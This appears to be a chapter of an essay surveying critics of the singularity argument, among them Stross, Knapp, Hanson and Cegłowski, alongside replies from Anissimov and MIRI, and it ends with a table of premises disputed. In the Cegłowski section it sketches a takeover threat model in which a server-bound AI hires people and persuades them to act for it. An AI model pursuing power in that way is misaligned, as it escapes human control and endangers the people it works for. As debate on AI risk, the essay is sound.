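The science-fiction writer Charles Stross kept getting email from readers of his novel *Accelerando* who assumed that he believed in the singularity. In *Three arguments against the singularity*, he gives them a short answer, "Santa Claus doesn't exist," and a longer one about AI, copying minds into computers, and the idea that we already live in a simulation. Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* brought the longer answer to a wider audience in June 2011. Stross admits that he can't prove a runaway won't happen.

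Stross argues that superhuman AI could only be reached through human-equivalent AI, which he thinks unlikely. Human intelligence grew out of a body and evolved to keep that body alive. People who pay for a machine will want it to understand them and do the work, without being lazy or moody or having its own aims. He predicts helpful machines with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain". He also expects ethical obstacles. If switching off a conscious program might be murder, governments may restrict the research, as they restrict research on human embryos.

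This denies premise 1 on social grounds, and it describes the AI that most people use in 2026 well. But an AI that only serves people is enough for Good's argument if they ask it to do AI research, and Anthropic's staff already do.

Some of Stross's readers made similar points at the time. One distrusted any argument that nobody will want to build something, because he could name half a dozen people who would build it tomorrow, including himself. Another said Stross had considered only AI modelled on people, and suspected that a machine trying to raise its own intelligence quickly, with no example to copy, would probably break itself. Stross agreed, and added that the human brain may be too specialised for running an ape's body to alter easily.

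That is an objection to premise 3, and a better argument than the one in the essay. It has lost some force since, because AI companies train and test a new model instead of altering the working one. A failed experiment wastes time and computing power but leaves the old model intact.

Hanson complained in *Stross on Singularity*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that Stross's essay was "strong on emotion, but weak on argument". He argued that we can infer little from AI's differences from people about when it will arrive, how fast it will improve, or how fast the economy will then grow. He suspected that Stross didn't disagree with believers very much. A commenter then quoted Stross as saying he was not convinced that the singularity wouldn't happen and was just "deathly tired" of its cheerleaders.

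Michael Anissimov, who worked for the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), replied to the reason Stross actually gave. He wrote that believers did want AI that improves itself and would build it whether or not Stross wanted it. He added, "Governments are not going to stop us," and said that if one country shut them down, they would go to another. A blogger at The New Atlantis compared this to a Bond villain's hideout and to Marxism, and called it the logic of "crusading totalitarianism".

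A prediction that nobody will build something fails if a few determined and well-funded people build it, so Anissimov had answered Stross. He had also treated laws as something to get around, which is what social critics accuse believers of doing. The blogger was right to object to that, but never considered whether governments could stop the research. Anissimov could also take criticism from The New Atlantis, which reported that on another occasion he credited its blog with helping him see a potentially serious problem in transhumanist thinking.

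Anissimov had claimed much more in an earlier reply to Stross. According to Futurismic's *Zingback! Anissimov vs Stross* (2009), he called the singularity very likely for every intelligent species that survives until it can enhance its own intelligence. He reasoned that engineers can improve intelligence and that early versions of the technology already existed. This supports premise 1, but humans are the only species we know of that builds computers, and they had not yet had a singularity.

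Alex Knapp, a Forbes blogger, soon joined the dispute. Futurismic's *Singularity beef, day 2* quotes his objection that nobody understood human thought well enough to work around the gaps, and that octopuses and dolphins think in ways that differ from ours in kind, not just in degree. Knapp called one of Anissimov's points "magical thinking", then apologised for the phrase. According to IEET's summary, he also argued that even a human-level AI would not be independent, self-motivated or well-rounded enough to set off an intelligence explosion. This clearly contradicts premise 3. Fifteen years later, METR's finding that AI models are still bad at designing new tests of AI gives his argument some support, at least on well-roundedness.

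By the time of a later talk, Stross was asking much the same questions as Carrico. He criticised his own profession for looking at "the shiny surface of new technologies" without asking how people will use them, or what hidden agenda is served by stories of progress.

### Cegłowski's six premises

Most critics of the singularity don't set out the argument they are attacking. Cegłowski (2016), in *Superintelligence*, does. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, gave this talk at a conference in Zagreb. He was responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book of the same name argues that an intelligence explosion could be catastrophic. Cegłowski lists the premises he thinks Bostrom needs:

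- Thinking minds exist.
- The brain works by ordinary physics.
- Many other kinds of mind are possible, perhaps including far more intelligent ones.
- Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
- An artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics.
- It would want to improve itself, whatever its other goals were.

MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) praises Cegłowski for laying out the argument well but makes a small correction to the last premise. Bostrom claims only that self-improvement would help an AI achieve many different goals, not that every AI will want to improve itself. MIRI counts eleven objections to the argument and eleven to how believing it affects people, and answers all of them.

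Several of the objections are to premise 3 of Good's argument. Cegłowski illustrates the proposed runaway with an imagined joke-telling robot that spends a weekend rewriting itself and is so funny by Monday that its makers die laughing. He doubts that minds can improve themselves this way. A surgeon, he argues, can't operate on the part of his own brain that is good at neurosurgery and repeat the procedure until he is the best neurosurgeon who ever lived. MIRI answered that software is different because a program that found a faster way to do its arithmetic could install the change and restart.

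Cegłowski also observed that AI was succeeding by pouring enormous amounts of data into fairly simple neural networks. These have no part that anyone can adjust to make them smarter, so improving them means training them again. He was largely right about the method, but wrong that it would prevent AI from improving AI. AI now speeds up AI research by writing code and running experiments, which help people train the next model. This process is much slower than the weekend he described for his robot, and it uses a great many chips.

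He added that children need years among people to become intelligent, so an AI might too. MIRI replied that a doctor who sees twenty patients a day, 250 days a year, for twenty years sees 100,000 patients, about as many as Britain's National Health Service deals with in 3.6 hours. A machine that learned from one year of the service's records would therefore have about 50,000 years of medical experience.

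The arithmetic is correct, but one year of records, however many patients it covers, can't show what a drug does in a patient's tenth year of taking it. MIRI had a good answer to the claim that AI must develop as slowly as a child, but none to economists' worry about slow experiments.

Cegłowski's first objection to premise 4 is that an AI on a server might be as helpless with us as Stephen Hawking would have been at talking an unwilling cat into its carrier. MIRI pointed out that an AI with an internet connection could hire someone to move the cat, and that people are much easier than cats to persuade with words. Cegłowski's next example is the Australian army's failure to wipe out emus in the 1930s. MIRI replied that the more intelligent side wins in the long run. Its example was the fight against rats, in which people moved from clubs to traps, poison and birth control, but rats still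 do very well in cities.

Cegłowski's best argument is that intelligence belongs to whole civilisations. If Intel's greatest chip designers were alone on a desert island, he says, they would need centuries to make a microchip. MIRI answered that one rack of computers could hold several villages of Einsteins, who would share every discovery instantly. This reply missed Cegłowski's point about bottlenecks. The designers on the island lack mines, factories and suppliers, not ideas, and more Einsteins would not provide what is missing.

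His argument from "Slavic pessimism" supports Bostrom's worry about superintelligence. He says people can't even build a secure webcam, so they won't manage to give a superintelligence reliably good values. MIRI agreed that this would be difficult and recommended AI with limited tasks, which would not require anyone to solve all of ethics first.

### The man in the funny robes

Cegłowski's other eleven objections use the outside view. He imagines visitors in robes who explain, with arguments he can't fault, that a UFO is coming in two years. He would still be right to think they belonged to a cult. He borrows a point from Scott Alexander, who as a young man found one crank history after another convincing, although they contradicted each other. Alexander concluded that his finding something convincing was not a sign that it was true.

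Believers usually give this argument less respect than it deserves. Suppose a brilliant friend can persuade you of 90% of the true things he argues for and 60% of the false ones. If you thought a claim had a 10% chance of being true, being persuaded by him should raise that only to about 14%. MIRI uses the same principle against Cegłowski. It maintains that an argument is useful only if it works better for true conclusions than for false ones, and that remarks about robes work equally well against anyone unusual. Both sides are applying Bayes' rule, but they disagree about whether a clever argument or a strange appearance is the less reliable guide.

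It is sensible to give some weight to the appearance of the people making an argument, unless the listener can check its steps. A listener who can should do so, and then has little further need to consider appearance.

Boing Boing (2016) recommended the talk as an explanation of why an "evidence-free, fuzzy idea" had won over so many brilliant people, and called the idea an irrational belief system. People still argue over the talk. When thoughtpeddler (2026) posted it on the forum Hacker News in June, one of the first commenters corrected its remarks about cheetahs.

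### Cults, ponies and the Rapture

Some popular dismissals do not deny any premise. The science journalist John Horgan has called the movement a cult, though he has also argued that neuroscientists know far too little about the brain to copy one soon, which does deny premise 1 for the near future. The writer Daniel Davies joked about ponies, and such jokes usually mean that anyone wishing for so much may as well wish for a pony too. Many others have compared the singularity to the Rapture, when some Christians believe God will lift the faithful to heaven. Cegłowski makes the comparison in detail. He says believers expect an all-powerful, all-knowing being that will be either benevolent or the Devil, tell everyone to act now, and need money.

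A prediction's resemblance to religious prophecy can be weak evidence against it. Suppose half of all false predictions of a transformed world resemble religious prophecy, but only a quarter of the true ones do. Noticing the resemblance should then halve the odds, lowering a 20% estimate to about 11%. A critic can't halve the odds again for the urgency and again for the fundraising, because these features tend to occur together. Steven Pinker's list of predicted futures that never arrived is a similar kind of evidence.

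The comparison becomes a genetic fallacy when a critic concludes that a claim is false because of where it came from or why people like it. Stross traced the idea of the singularity to Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian thinker who hoped that science would raise the dead. This origin doesn't refute the idea, just as Newton's religious beliefs don't refute his laws of motion.

In a LessWrong discussion of that essay, *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture*, readers also considered a paper that accuses singularity believers of fideism, belief based on faith instead of argument. One reader objected that if its authors thought the singularity improbable, they should give their arguments against it. The reader then gave a good one. People have human-level intelligence but had not yet built human-level AI, so human-level minds seem to be bad at AI research, and an AI at that level would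 not improve itself quickly either. This objection at least disputes premise 3, though a believer can reply that thousands of copies could work on the problem without sleeping.

### The same test for believers

Believers also choose easy targets and guess at motives. Anissimov told Knapp and Stross to stop "making toasts to the eternal superiority of Homo sapiens sapiens" and suggested that they wanted human intelligence to be mystical. This turns the critics' charge of religious thinking back on them, and it is no better as an argument. Stross's stated reasons were about customers and ethics, and Knapp's were about how little anyone knew.

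MIRI's answer to Cegłowski has a similar lapse. MIRI argues that arguments matter more than who makes them, but then adds that the cause looks respectable anyway and lists well-known AI researchers who take it seriously. For a listener who can't judge the arguments, those names are some evidence, but so is a cult-like appearance, such as the robes in Cegłowski's comparison.

At the end, MIRI more usefully named five beliefs that most of its case depends on, and said it would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski if it gave up any of them. One is that computing power can feed back into self-improvement, with doubling times closer to weeks than to years. That gives a critic of premise 3 a specific claim to dispute. Premise 4 gets much less attention. The closest belief on the list is that more computational ability leads to more power, other things being equal. The list doesn't mention factories,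 customers or regulators, although Max More had raised most of these obstacles in 1998.

Kurzweil's neglect of economists was worse, since he made forecasts about growth and share prices. Other believers did take on serious critics. The collected debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky runs to about sixty chapters and includes a live debate from 2011. The two didn't entirely reach an understanding. Near the end of the original exchange, Hanson published a post called "What Core Argument?", and Yudkowsky followed it with "What I Think, If Not Why". In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a detailed critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He hoped the institute would either answer his objections or concede them and improve, and said that in some circumstances he would try to raise money for it. Its staff replied at length. The group behind *AI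 2027* has since answered Narayanan and Kapoor.

The table gives each critic's main target and the best reply to it.

| Critic | Premise denied | Reason | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordmann | None, but he denies accelerating change | His grandmother saw more progress than he did | An intelligence explosion doesn't require past acceleration |
| Carrico | 1 | Believers don't know what "intelligent" means | Their motives and vocabulary don't settle what machines can do |
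| Stross | 1 | Customers want servants, not independent minds | A servant can do AI research |
| Knapp | 3 | AI would be too narrow and have no motives of its own | People can supply the motives |
| Cegłowski | 3 and 4 | Minds are hard to improve, and power depends on a whole civilisation | AI already helps to build better AI, though it still needs factories |
| Quiggin | 4 | Most of the economy doesn't improve as computers do | AI may take over the slow steps or avoid them |
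| Horgan ("cult") and Davies | None | Believers resemble a sect or are wishing for too much | A resemblance is weak evidence, and a wish can come true |
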